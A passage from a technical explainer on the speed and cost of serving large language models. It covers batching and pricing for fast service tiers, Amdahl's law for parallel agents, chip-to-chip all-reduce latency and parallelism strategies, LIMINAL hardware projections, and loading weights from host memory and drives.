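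The thousandfold penalty is too high for the H100. The post's figure comes from dividing 3,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second by 3 TB/s of bandwidth, but each weight takes two operations, and Erdil gives the chip's 8-bit speed as 2,000 trillion operations per second. The break-even formula gives a penalty of about 300, so at the same ten minutes a day, the minimum is about 42,000 customers.

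The type of model matters more than this correction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's break-even batch is 9,600 simultaneous requests, which would take about 1.4 million customers to reach. Long conversations have the opposite effect, because batching saves little on them. In the Llama 3 405B example, serving a lone user requires reading 422 GB per token, and no provider can get below 16.5 GB, so the lone user needs at most 26 times as much reading per token.

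A lone user who can afford the hardware gets answers at least as fast as a large provider would deliver on the same machine, because the machine doesn't have to fetch caches or experts for anyone else. The only disadvantage is the higher cost.

### What fast service costs

A provider can sell faster answers by running smaller batches. In the Llama 3 405B table, cutting the batch from 100 requests to 25 makes each answer 2.5 times faster but uses 1.6 times as much machine time per token. Spreading the model over more chips, or using chips with faster memory, also speeds up each answer. Anthropic describes its fast mode as the same model in a configuration that "prioritizes speed over cost efficiency", but it doesn't publish its batch sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain comes from smaller batches.

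The following prices from late 2026, in dollars per million output tokens, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Anthropic's other product pages.

| Model | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $80 | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $20 | $30, rising to $60 in March 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 | – |
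| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | – |

Anthropic advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for its fast modes. OpenAI gives the same figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, with a target of more than 80 tokens per second.

Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI charges $20 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra when the work is submitted as a batch job. For background requests, it takes 30% off the standard price if it may take up to two hours to finish, and 40% off if it may take up to eight. Such requests can fill otherwise empty places in a batch. From March 2027, a million output tokens will cost between $20 and $240, depending on how soon the customer wants them.

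At standard speed, the large models of 2026 produce about 50 to 80 tokens per second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists 78.1 for DeepSeek's model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reaches up to 750 tokens per second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54.

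The price of faster answers is only a loose guide to the cost of providing them. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, recorded that Anthropic launched its fast mode in February at six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. A few versions later, VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode* reported that the price had fallen to twice the standard rate, with the same speed-up. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run the service, or may have set a high price at first to ration scarce machines.

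Customers also differ in what they will pay for speed. Erdil could match the prices and speeds of 2024 by assuming that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it arrives. On that assumption, tokens that arrive 2.5 times as fast would be worth almost 16 times as much, so no one would choose standard service when fast mode costs only double. The assumption can't hold for everyone. Anthropic recommends standard mode for long autonomous tasks, and OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against fast mode for large data-processing jobs.

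### When many slow copies can replace a fast one

Throughput is much easier to increase than serial speed, and for some tasks a thousand ordinary copies of a model can easily do the work of one very fast copy. A thousand copies can read a thousand contracts in the time one copy takes to read one. They can also make separate attempts at the same problem, provided there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a single copy needs 20 attempts on average, but with 100 copies working in parallel there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds on its first try.

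Copies help much less when each step depends on the result of the one before. An engineer looking for a bug runs a test, and the result determines which test to run next. Each token in a model's chain of reasoning likewise depends on the tokens before it. At 54 tokens per second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes 31 minutes. A thousand copies would produce a thousand such chains, but each would still take 31 minutes. At 750 tokens per second, a single copy would finish its chain in just over two minutes.

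Most real tasks combine both kinds of work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the benefit of adding processors. The usual form of Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

where f is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of copies. Suppose a job takes one AI agent ten hours, and nine of those hours' work can be divided evenly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are other AI agents working under its direction. With a thousand of them, the nine hours shrink to about half a minute, but the remaining hour is still an hour, so the speed-up is 9.9. A million subagents would only bring it to 10. A single copy running 14 times faster would finish the whole job in 43 minutes.

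The formula also overstates what the copies can do, because it leaves out the work of coordinating them. If the lead agent writes a separate 200-token brief for each of a thousand subagents at 54 tokens per second, the briefs alone take about an hour. If it instead briefs 32 deputies, each of which briefs 32 others, all of them can be working in about four minutes. The results still have to return through the deputies, and an agent has to reconcile any that conflict.

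The same law limits the gain from faster token generation. An agent spends part of its time waiting for programs to run, websites to respond or people to reply, and a faster model doesn't shorten those waits. If they take up 30% of a job, generating tokens 14 times faster makes the job only 2.9 times faster. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let its researchers replace overnight batches of experiments with several rounds in a working day. That is possible only if the model's work took up most of the night, because a faster model doesn't reduce the computing time the experiments themselves need.

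Extra copies can sometimes speed up a chain of dependent steps by guessing. While a test is running, one copy can prepare the next step for a pass and another for a failure, so the step that is needed is already under way when the result arrives. But the number of copies doubles with each further test, so looking ten tests ahead takes 1,024. Guessing is therefore practical only for a few steps at a time, or where one result is much more likely than the others.

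## Delays between chips that share one model

Splitting one copy of a model across several chips can speed up a chain of dependent steps, which running extra copies cannot do. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the weights and all read their shares at once, a single stream gets eight times the memory bandwidth. But the chips have to combine their results many times per token, and each time they wait for data to cross the links between them. Past a certain number of chips, the added waiting outweighs the time saved on reading.

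### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across chips, so each chip does part of every matrix multiplication. In the earlier example, the inner product of 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, one chip could handle the first two pairs and get 4 + 10 = 14, while a second chip handles the last pair and gets 18. Neither has the answer, 32, until they add their results. In a language model, the chips add whole vectors of partial results, and every chip receives the total, in an exchange called an all-reduce.

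The usual arrangement needs two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward part (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026, *SiFAR*). That makes 160 per token for the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B. The next step of the calculation needs the total from each all-reduce, so the chips can't simply carry on while they wait for it.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a set of whole layers. With eight chips, the first would take layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3 70B, the second layers 11 to 20, and so on. The chips communicate only seven times per token, when one passes the vector to the next. But the layers run in order, so only one chip works on a token at a time, and it reads weights at the bandwidth of a single chip. Reading all 140 GB of weights still takes 42 milliseconds on H100s, however many share the model.

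An eight-stage pipeline increases throughput because it can process eight batches at once, each at a different stage. Erdil sees little reason to use a pipeline for inference on NVIDIA's chips, since separate copies of the model give the same benefit with less communication. The exception is a model too large to fit in the memory of the chips that would run each copy.

Mixture-of-experts models allow a third arrangement, expert parallelism, which places whole experts on different chips. It needs much less communication than tensor parallelism because each token's vector goes only to the chips that hold its chosen experts. For a single stream, though, it leaves most of the memory bandwidth unused. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of its 256 routed experts for each token, so at most eight chips read routed-expert weights in a given layer.

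### How chips add up their results

Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, compare several ways to carry out an all-reduce. Among eight chips, they work out as follows:

| Method | What the chips do | Steps in sequence | Data each chip sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Pass partial sums round a circle, then pass the totals round | 14 | 1.75 vectors |
| Recursive doubling | Swap sums with one partner, then a second, then a third | 3 | 3 vectors |
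| One-shot | Send the whole vector to every other chip | 1 | 7 vectors |
| Two-shot | Add up one eighth of the vector each, then send the result to every other chip | 2 | 1.75 vectors |

The ring method suits large messages because it sends little data and keeps every link busy. Messages in single-stream decode are tiny. Llama 3 70B's vector has 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at two bytes each, and an H100 can send that to a neighbour in about 0.04 microseconds at its link speed of 450 GB/s. The delay for such small messages depends much more on the number of steps than on the amount of data, so software for fast decoding uses the one-shot or two-shot method.

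Even so, an all-reduce takes far longer than 0.04 microseconds. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, measured 2.5 microseconds for a 1 KB message among eight H100s and 3.3 microseconds among eight B300s, which are three years newer. A signal travels through a metre of cable in about 5 nanoseconds, so nearly all of the delay arises in the chips, the switches and the software.

### The number of chips that gives the fastest answer

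Erdil's formula for the time per token adds the time spent waiting for communication between chips to the time spent reading from memory. It assumes that the chips communicate in a ring and that each hop from one chip to the next takes a fixed time, h. A ring of R chips needs R − 1 hops to add up the results and another R − 1 to distribute them, so one all-reduce takes 2(R − 1)h.

R is smaller than the total number of chips, N, because with many chips it is most efficient to cut each table of weights into a grid, by both rows and columns. On 25 chips in a five-by-five grid, each inner product is spread across five chips, and only those five have to add up their results. In general, R is about √N. The drawback of cutting both ways is that every multiplication needs its own all-reduce. A layer has four multiplications in sequence: one that produces the queries, keys and values, one that follows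 attention, and two in the feed-forward part.

For a model with L layers, n all-reduces per layer and W bytes of weights, on chips with bandwidth B:

time per token = 2Lnh(√N − 1) + W / (NB)

The first term grows with the number of chips and the second shrinks, so their sum has a minimum. To find it, write a for Lnh, the time for one hop in every all-reduce, and m for W / B, the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The time is shortest where its slope is zero:

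a / √N − m / N² = 0

N = (m / a)^(2/3)

Putting this N back into the formula gives:

shortest time per token = 3 × a^(2/3) × m^(1/3) − 2a

For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, with four all-reduces per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, a is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. On H100s, m is 41.8 milliseconds. The best number of chips is therefore (41.8 / 0.32)^(2/3), or about 26, and the shortest time is 4.2 milliseconds, which is 236 tokens per second. (Erdil prints 234, from a slightly lower bandwidth.)

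| H100s | Reading weights | Waiting for other chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 195 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 102 |

The machine answers fastest with 26 chips, though it still spends over 60% of its time waiting. Adding more chips makes answers both slower and more expensive.

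Doubling memory bandwidth raises the best speed less than halving the delay per hop does. Twice the bandwidth raises it from 236 to 310 tokens per second, on 16 chips, while half the delay raises it to 364, on 41 chips. When the best N is large, the formula is roughly 3 × a^(2/3) × m^(1/3), so speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth but with the two-thirds power of any improvement in delay. The market in 2024 gives some support for this. Groq's chips had about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, which implies a speedup of about 2.9 times, the cube root of 24. Erdil found them two to three times as fast as the quickest service on NVIDIA hardware.

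The formula also implies that deep models are slower than wide ones with the same number of weights, because every layer adds all-reduces. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in one well-known family of models, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. Google's PaLM models fit this well. Their shortest times per token on Google's own chips were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. The largest model has 67.5 times as many weights as the smallest and took 8 times as long, which is close to the square root of 67.5, about 8.2.

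Assuming 1 microsecond per hop leaves out the time needed to start each exchange. Erdil's fuller model adds about 4 microseconds to launch each kernel and a fixed 6.8 microseconds per all-reduce, a figure taken from the tuning code of NCCL, NVIDIA's standard communication library. It predicts that Llama 3 70B, with 8-bit weights, can generate at most 105 tokens per second on V100s and 152 on H100s, although the H100 has almost four times the memory bandwidth.

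However, software has since improved. For eight chips, the simple formula gives 3.7 microseconds per all-reduce, but Wang and colleagues measured 2.5 microseconds on H100s. The ring is also a poor choice for a large group, as Erdil acknowledges. A method with fewer steps would move the optimum to more chips and a higher speed.

Taneja and colleagues measured how far a real model falls short of the ideal by running Llama 3.1 8B on H200s, using a megakernel to avoid the pauses between kernels. Going from one chip to eight cut the time per token from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, so eight times the bandwidth gave 1.9 times the speed. All-reduces took up 30% of the 1.43 milliseconds. Without them, the time would still have been about 1 millisecond, compared with 0.34 for a perfect eightfold speed-up. Delays inside each chip therefore added more time than the all-reduces did.

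### LIMINAL: how fast future hardware could go

A group at NVIDIA used a similar formula to compare current and future memory technologies. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *LIMINAL*, named their study after the model they built, which calculates:

time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + waiting time

The waiting time is the delay per exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges per layer and the number of layers. If the model also runs as a pipeline, each handover between stages adds 0.1 microseconds. For mixture-of-experts models, LIMINAL includes the time to route tokens and to wait for the busiest expert.

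The study's first version, *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), assumed three exchanges per layer. Each took 0.2 microseconds among fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in larger groups, up to a maximum of 128 chips. These figures came from fast specialised links, not from GPUs. The model also assumed 8-bit weights, no software overhead, and chips that always fetch the right data in advance. Davies and colleagues applied it to five hypothetical processors:

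| Memory | Bandwidth per unit | Capacity per unit | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 TB/s | 96 GB | Similar to half a Blackwell GPU |
| HBM4 | 18 TB/s | 192 GB | The next generation of HBM |
| 3D-DRAM | 30 TB/s | 36 GB | DRAM stacked in an advanced 3D design |
| SRAM | 117 TB/s | 0.5 GB | All data on the processor chip |
| Wafer-scale SRAM | 2,250 TB/s | 11 GB | 25 processors on one wafer, with exchanges in 0.8 µs |

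The next table shows the study's calculated serial speeds with HBM3 for a text of 128,000 tokens. Its last two columns come from *Serving Intelligence*, a set of undated slides by Sankaralingam, one of the study's authors, and are based on HBM3 and a fast switch.

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips | 8 chips (slides) | 128 chips (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 378 | 990 | 1,900 | 381 | 2,100 |
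| Llama 3 405B | 80 | 271 | 743 | 80 | 780 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 195 | 657 | 522 | 2,400 |

*Tokens per second for one user.*

The Llama figures barely changed, but the speed given for DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips rose tenfold. The first version assumed that every token required reading all of the model's weights, including those of experts the token didn't use. The new figure is consistent with reading only the 61 billion weights that Sankaralingam lists as active. The slides are therefore the better guide to mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the large open models of 2026.

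Faster memory raised these speeds, but not in proportion to its bandwidth. HBM4 had 4.5 times the bandwidth of HBM3, and 3D-DRAM had 7.5 times, but each only roughly doubled the serial speed for Llama 3 405B. For Llama 3 70B with short texts, the wafer-scale design was 1.6 times as fast, despite having far more bandwidth. Davies and colleagues concluded that 3D-DRAM, SRAM and wafer-scale designs could sustain 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, even with 128,000 tokens of text. Elsewhere in the same version of the paper, they found that the two SRAM designs couldn't hold texts of that length even for small models.

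The waiting time explains the upper end of that range. Llama 3 70B requires 240 exchanges between chips per token, which take 0.36 milliseconds in total at 1.5 microseconds each. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model couldn't generate more than 2,778 tokens per second.

Davies and colleagues therefore singled out the delay per exchange, which they said must be around 1 microsecond if fast memory is to be of much use. Their formula shows why. These are its results for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips with a short text:

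| Delay per exchange | HBM3 | 3D-DRAM | Gain from 7.5 times the bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µs | 219 | 257 | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 µs | 576 | 952 | 1.7 times |
| 1.5 µs | 736 | 1,490 | 2.0 times |
| 1 µs | 855 | 2,070 | 2.4 times |
| 0.2 µs | 1,150 | 5,520 | 4.8 times |

When chips take 10 microseconds to exchange data, an operator who paid for the better memory would hardly notice the difference. The same table also supports using many chips, since 128 HBM3 chips with this delay are still more than twice as fast as eight chips that exchange data in 0.2 microseconds.

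The evidence for these numbers differs between versions of the paper. In the first, Davies and colleagues tested one large multiplication on an H100, which took five times as long as LIMINAL predicted. LIMINAL's speeds were also 1.6 to 2.3 times those from a detailed simulation of an unnamed commercial chip. The later version reports a mean error of 7.6% against language models running on existing hardware. That result doesn't confirm the assumed delay for 128 chips, and the best measured delays on GPUs are above 2 microseconds for groups of only four or eight.

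The first version concluded that hardware could easily reach 2,000 tokens per second per user, but that 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter texts or other new algorithms. According to the later version, only large gains beyond 10,000 would need algorithmic advances. Sankaralingam's slides estimate that established technology can reach up to 5,000, and that 50,000 to 100,000 would need new algorithms. The 5,000 figure is for GPT-OSS-120B, which uses only about 5 billion weights per token, while Llama 3 405B remains at 780.

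At 10,000 tokens per second, each token takes 100 microseconds. Llama 3 405B needs 378 exchanges between chips per token, so each exchange would have to take less than 0.26 microseconds, even if reading the weights took no time. The 10,000 barrier isn't a physical limit. If 128 chips with 3D-DRAM could exchange data in 0.2 microseconds, LIMINAL's formula would give Llama 3 70B about 15,000 tokens per second with no change to the algorithm. Nobody has shown exchanges that fast among 128 AI processors, so the barrier is mostly a forecast of how fast networks will be.

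### Making each exchange faster

Much of the delay in an all-reduce comes from checking that it is safe to proceed. A chip mustn't read its neighbours' results before they are complete, or overwrite its own while another chip is still reading them. The usual safeguard is a barrier, where each chip signals all the others and waits for a signal from each of them. Taneja and colleagues found that the barriers before and after the transfer took up 32% to 62% of the time for an all-reduce with small messages.

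Software can do the same job without barriers. The receiving chip fills its memory in advance with a value that never occurs in real data. When the value changes, the data has arrived and the chip can use it at once. The chips alternate between two areas of memory to avoid overwriting data that other chips have not finished using.

Taneja and colleagues also let chips fetch data before knowing whether it was ready. Each chip adds a marker number to its data, and the all-reduce sums the markers along with the data. With eight chips, a total of eight times the marker means all the data was valid. Otherwise, the chips repeat the exchange. Repeats are rare because the chips do identical work and stay closely in step.

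In the ordinary one-shot method, each of eight chips receives seven vectors and adds them up. NVIDIA's recent switches can help by collecting the vectors, adding them and sending back one total. In current software, each chip usually requests only its share of the total from the switch, then sends that share to the other chips. Taneja and colleagues had every chip request the whole total, which duplicates the switch's work but removes the step of sending shares between chips.

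| Study | Hardware | Change in all-reduce delay | Change in token generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 4 GB200s | From 11.0 to 2.37 µs for small messages | 8.7% less time per token for Llama 3.1 70B |
| Taneja and colleagues | 8 H200s | Up to 52% shorter | 18.6% faster for Llama 3.1 8B, 13.1% for Qwen3.5-397B |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 B300s | 28.8% shorter (median) | 1.7% to 6.8% less time per token for DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

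The gains in the last column are much smaller because all-reduces are only part of the work. In a workload that Wang and colleagues profiled, they took 1.68 of 14.73 milliseconds per step, so eliminating them would have saved at most 11.4%. Those tests also served at least 16 requests at a time. Most of flash-comm's advantage came with messages of half a megabyte or more, and between 4 and 16 KB it was slightly slower than the software it replaced. A single stream of Llama 3 70B sends 16 KB messages, so it would gain little or nothing. Communication matters more in the tests by Taneja and colleagues, where removing it would have made Llama 3.1 8B 43% faster.

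Better software could shorten these delays only slightly on current chips. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method is within 7% of the shortest delay the hardware allows, which would be about 2.2 microseconds for four GB200s. The 1.5 microseconds that LIMINAL assumes for 128 chips would therefore require different hardware.

Ma and Patterson propose several ways to reduce these delays. A chip could put small incoming messages straight into its SRAM instead of its external DRAM, and designers could place the arithmetic circuits closer to the network connection. They also suggest that if a message is late, the chip could use an earlier result or made-up data instead, provided the model's answers remained good enough. More memory per chip would help too, because a model that fits on fewer chips needs a smaller network.

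### Using the waiting time

When a server handles a large batch, it can split the batch in two and compute on one half while data for the other half is in transit, but a single stream can't be split this way. Taneja and colleagues combined an all-reduce with the multiplication before it, sending each part of the result as soon as it was ready. Similarly, they found that this had little effect on small batches, because the multiplication involves too little arithmetic to cover the wait.

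However, the chips can fetch the next step's weights while they wait, as a megakernel does. Cache space limits how many weights they can fetch early. A layer of a 70-billion-weight model is 1.75 GB, and an H100's L2 cache holds 50 MB. Erdil calculates that 35 H100s could together hold a whole layer in their caches, so most of the network delay would overlap with reading weights.

If reading and waiting overlapped completely, the time per token would be the longer of the two instead of their sum. In the example with Llama 3 70B, the best speed would nearly double, from 236 to about 455 tokens per second on 19 chips, because reading and waiting take similar amounts of time. The benefit is much smaller when waiting takes much longer than reading. LIMINAL doesn't account for this overlap, but with 3D-DRAM and exchanges of 1.5 microseconds, overlap would raise the speed of Llama 3 405B only from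 1,490 to 1,760 tokens per second.

A change to the model's design can remove some exchanges. In Google's PaLM, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer both work from the layer's input, so the chips can run them at the same time. This cuts the number of all-reduces in sequence from four to two. In Erdil's formula, that has the same effect as halving the delay per hop, so a model of Llama 3 70B's size would reach 364 tokens per second. The developer has to choose this design before training.

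### Networks with fewer steps

A better-connected network reduces the number of hops. If 256 H100s form a 16 by 16 grid, 16 chips take part in each all-reduce. A ring of 16 needs 30 hops, and Llama 3 70B would run at 102 tokens per second. With recursive doubling, 16 chips need only four steps. If each step still took 1 microsecond, the waiting time would fall from 9.6 to 1.3 milliseconds and the speed would rise to about 690 tokens per second. Each chip would need a quick route to four different partners, which a simple ring doesn't provide. Ma and Patterson recommend highly connected layouts for this reason, even where they reduce bandwidth.

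Rack-scale systems connect every chip to every other through switches. The older DGX H100 connects eight GPUs this way, and data for other servers crosses a network with a ninth of the bandwidth per GPU. In the NCCL figures that Erdil used, each doubling of the number of servers added 10 microseconds to an all-reduce. A Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs through switches, so a model can use their combined bandwidth without sending data over the slower network.

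The 72 GPUs could read Llama 3 70B's 140 GB of weights in 0.1 milliseconds. An all-reduce takes 2.37 microseconds on four GB200s. If it took the same time on the 72 GPUs, four all-reduces per layer would add 0.76 milliseconds per token, and the model would generate about 1,160 tokens per second. The GPUs would spend nearly 90% of the time waiting for all-reduces, so doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the speed by only 6%.

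This is probably too optimistic, because the delay tends to grow with group size. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) used measurements on H200s to simulate larger systems, including racks of 72 GPUs. It found that faster links brought diminishing returns in such racks, especially once the simulation included the time chips spend synchronising. The simulations covered training, which sends larger messages than decode, so faster links should help decode even less.

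Groups larger than a rack usually need a second level of switches, which adds delay. An electronic switch reads each packet of data and decides where to send it, while an optical circuit switch sets up a fixed path and lets the light pass straight through. Changing the paths takes too long to do for every token, but Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* that an operator can set them once, when installing the model. After the operator has decided how to divide the model among the chips, the same groups of chips exchange data for every token. Even in a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts changes only how much data each chip sends, because the software contacts every chip in the group anyway.

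One example is a model with 5 trillion weights and 128 layers on 512 chips. Each token requires 513 exchanges between the chips, four per layer and one at the end. With a single request, most messages are between 66 bytes and 4 KB. Each chip has a limited number of optical ports, and the designer can use a spare one either for a shortcut that saves a step or for a second path that doubles the bandwidth between two chips. For messages of a few kilobytes, the shortcut usually helps more.

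In simulations of a 576-chip system, Thürmer and colleagues found that an all-optical network raised each user's speed by up to 65% over electronic switches. The electronic network was a cheap design whose upper level could carry only a quarter of the traffic the chips could send, so the gain over a full-capacity network may well be smaller. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Salience Labs, which develops optical switches.

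## Disks, host memory and the buses that connect them

If a model doesn't fit in the HBM of the available GPUs, some of its data has to stay in host memory or on a drive. The GPU usually fetches that data over PCIe, the standard bus that connects GPUs, drives and network cards to the CPU. *MELINOE* (2026) lists the bandwidth of a full-width PCIe slot as 64 GB/s in the fifth generation and 32 GB/s in the fourth.

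### A 140 GB model outside HBM

The speed limit for one stream still applies, but the slowest link now sets the bandwidth. The table shows the limit for a model with 140 GB of weights and a negligible KV cache. The flash card is the one in Ma and Patterson's estimates.

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Time per token | Time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (if they fitted) | 3,350 GB/s | 42 ms | 42 seconds |
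| Host memory, over PCIe | 64 GB/s | 2.2 s | 36 minutes |
| Flash card | 4 GB/s | 35 s | 9.7 hours |
| Hard disk | 0.25 GB/s | 9 min 20 s | 6.5 days |

Even host memory is over a hundred times too slow to match the 50 to 80 tokens per second of today's large models. Keeping part of the model in HBM doesn't help much. If an H100 held half the weights, the other 70 GB would still take 1.1 seconds per token to cross the bus.

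The bus is slower than the host memory it connects to the GPU. *I/O for LLM Inference* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives 300 to 400 GB/s for the host memory of an H100 server. Decode needs so little arithmetic that the CPU can do it, reading the weights directly from host memory. That would take about 0.4 seconds per token, roughly five times faster than sending the weights to the GPU. A faster link between CPU and GPU has a similar effect. At the 304 GB/s that Graddon and colleagues measured on a Grace–Blackwell system, reading the weights would take 0.46 seconds.

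Faster drives, or more of them, help only until they use all of the bus's bandwidth. Chowdhury lists server drives that read 7 to 14 GB/s, which would take 10 to 20 seconds instead of the flash card's 35. Five of the fastest would saturate one GPU's PCIe slot.

### Sharing slow reads among many requests

Slow reads matter less when nobody is waiting for an individual answer. For this kind of work, *FlexGen* (2023) ran very large models on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory. It spread the weights and KV caches over the GPU, host memory and disk, and processed requests in large batches.

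In the PCIe example, one pass over the weights takes 2.2 seconds whether it serves one request or a hundred. A machine working on 100 short documents at a time could make about 13,000 passes in an eight-hour night and write 1.3 million tokens. With the weights on the flash card, it would write about 82,000. To keep the H100's arithmetic units busy over PCIe, the batch would have to grow from 295 requests to about 15,500, and their KV caches would run out of space long before that.

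### Reading only part of the model

Apple's *LLM in a flash* (2023) instead reduced the number of bytes read per token. In some models, most neurons output zero for any given token, so the software can skip their weights. The method kept the weights of recently used neurons in memory and rearranged the rest into larger blocks to reduce the time lost to the drive's latency. It ran models up to twice the size of the available memory, and was up to 4 times faster than simple loading on a CPU and up to 20 times faster on a GPU.

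This approach suits mixture-of-experts models particularly well. Suram (2026), in *Cacheable by Design*, ran a 134 GB version of Qwen3-235B on a desktop computer with 8 GB of GPU memory, 32 GB of host memory and a drive that reads 2.4 GB/s. Each token needs about 12 GB of weights, so the drive alone would allow 0.2 tokens per second. The computer generated 0.13 tokens per second from a cold start and 0.44 once its memory held recently used experts. The faster rate requires 5.3 GB/s of weights, so more than half of the data must have come from memory, although Suram presents 0.44 as the drive's limit.

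A token often uses some of the same experts as the one before it. In a simulation based on a smaller Qwen3 model, Suram found that a cache holding 13% of the experts could serve 66% of the requests for them. Reaching 10 tokens per second on the desktop would take a hit rate of about 95%, which means keeping 70 GB of experts in fast memory. Eight batched streams together produced only 48% more tokens than a single stream, and 32 produced fewer tokens than a single stream because the operating system kept swapping data in and out.

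Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748.5 billion weights, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The compressed model takes up 338 GiB (363 GB) on the laptop's drive. The weights that every token needs stay in memory, and each token uses six of the 384 routed experts in each of 40 layers, so the laptop reads only about 2 GiB from the drive per token. It generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second in complete requests.

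The laptop can't fetch all of a token's experts in advance, because each layer chooses its experts based on the results of the layers before it. The drive has to wait for each choice, and the GPU has to wait for the drive. Li's program predicts the next layer's experts and starts reading them early, which made decode 21% faster in a controlled test but required 5.4% more reading. Prompts are a bigger problem, because their many tokens together use most of the experts. With a prompt of 3,764 tokens, the first output token took 309 seconds.

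Software can avoid this wait if it can determine in advance which data to fetch. DeepSeek's Engram, described in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), adds large lookup tables to a model and uses short sequences of input tokens to find entries in them. The addresses depend only on the text, so the server can fetch the entries from host memory while the GPU works on earlier layers. Each token requires only about 5 KB per layer in the configuration that *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) examined.

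*Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) measured the time needed to fetch table entries on four H200s with 190 GiB of tables in host memory. Fetching took 20 to 160 microseconds per decode step, less than 1% of the step's total time. Host memory can therefore hold a large part of a model without slowing it much, if each token needs very little of that part. At 1,000 tokens per second, however, 160 microseconds would be 16% of the time available for each token, so the server would have to hide the delay completely.

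### Loading a model at start-up

A server that keeps its model in HBM still has to load it once. At 14 GB/s, the 140 GB model takes 10 seconds to read. Llama 3 405B at 16 bits is 810 GB and takes 58 seconds, or 54 minutes from a hard disk. This loading time limits how quickly a provider can start extra copies, but it doesn't slow down a model that is already running.

Actual start-up times are much longer than these reading times. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with over 400 billion. The researchers found that the software loads tables of weights one after another, in irregular sizes that don't suit the drive. By combining small reads and running independent steps at the same time, they loaded models up to 32 times faster and cut the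 total start-up time by a factor of up to 7.2.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, found that loading weights from a local drive took only 5% to 11% of the start-up time for small models, those with 1 to 14 billion weights. One 7-billion-weight model took 74.3 seconds to start, including 6.9 seconds to load the weights and 24.4 seconds to compile the model's code. They made starts 4.1 to 5.2 times faster by sharing the results of work such as compilation between servers and doing general set-up in advance.

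*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for a model of similar size. Restarting it took about 11 seconds when host memory still held the weights, but a first start from storage took roughly 18 times as long, mostly because the weights had to be read. Both results can be right because the share of time spent reading depends on the storage as well as the model. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) found that loading time grows in proportion to model size, while several other steps take about the same time for every model. Storage therefore matters most for very large models and slow drives.

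### Agents that stop to use tools

An AI agent pauses while it waits for a tool to finish. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) examined recorded coding sessions and found pauses ranging from milliseconds, when the agent was reading a file, to minutes, when it was waiting for a person or another agent. During a pause, the agent's KV cache takes up HBM that other requests could use.

The server can either delete the cache and run prefill again later, or move the cache to host memory or a drive and reload it. An H100 could reload Llama 3 70B's 42.9 GB cache for 128,000 tokens in 0.7 seconds from host memory, 3.1 seconds from a 14 GB/s drive or 11 seconds from the flash card. Recomputing it would take about 40 seconds at the H100's full rated speed. The advantage of reloading grows with the length of the text, because the cache grows in proportion to the text's length while the arithmetic of attention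 grows with its square.

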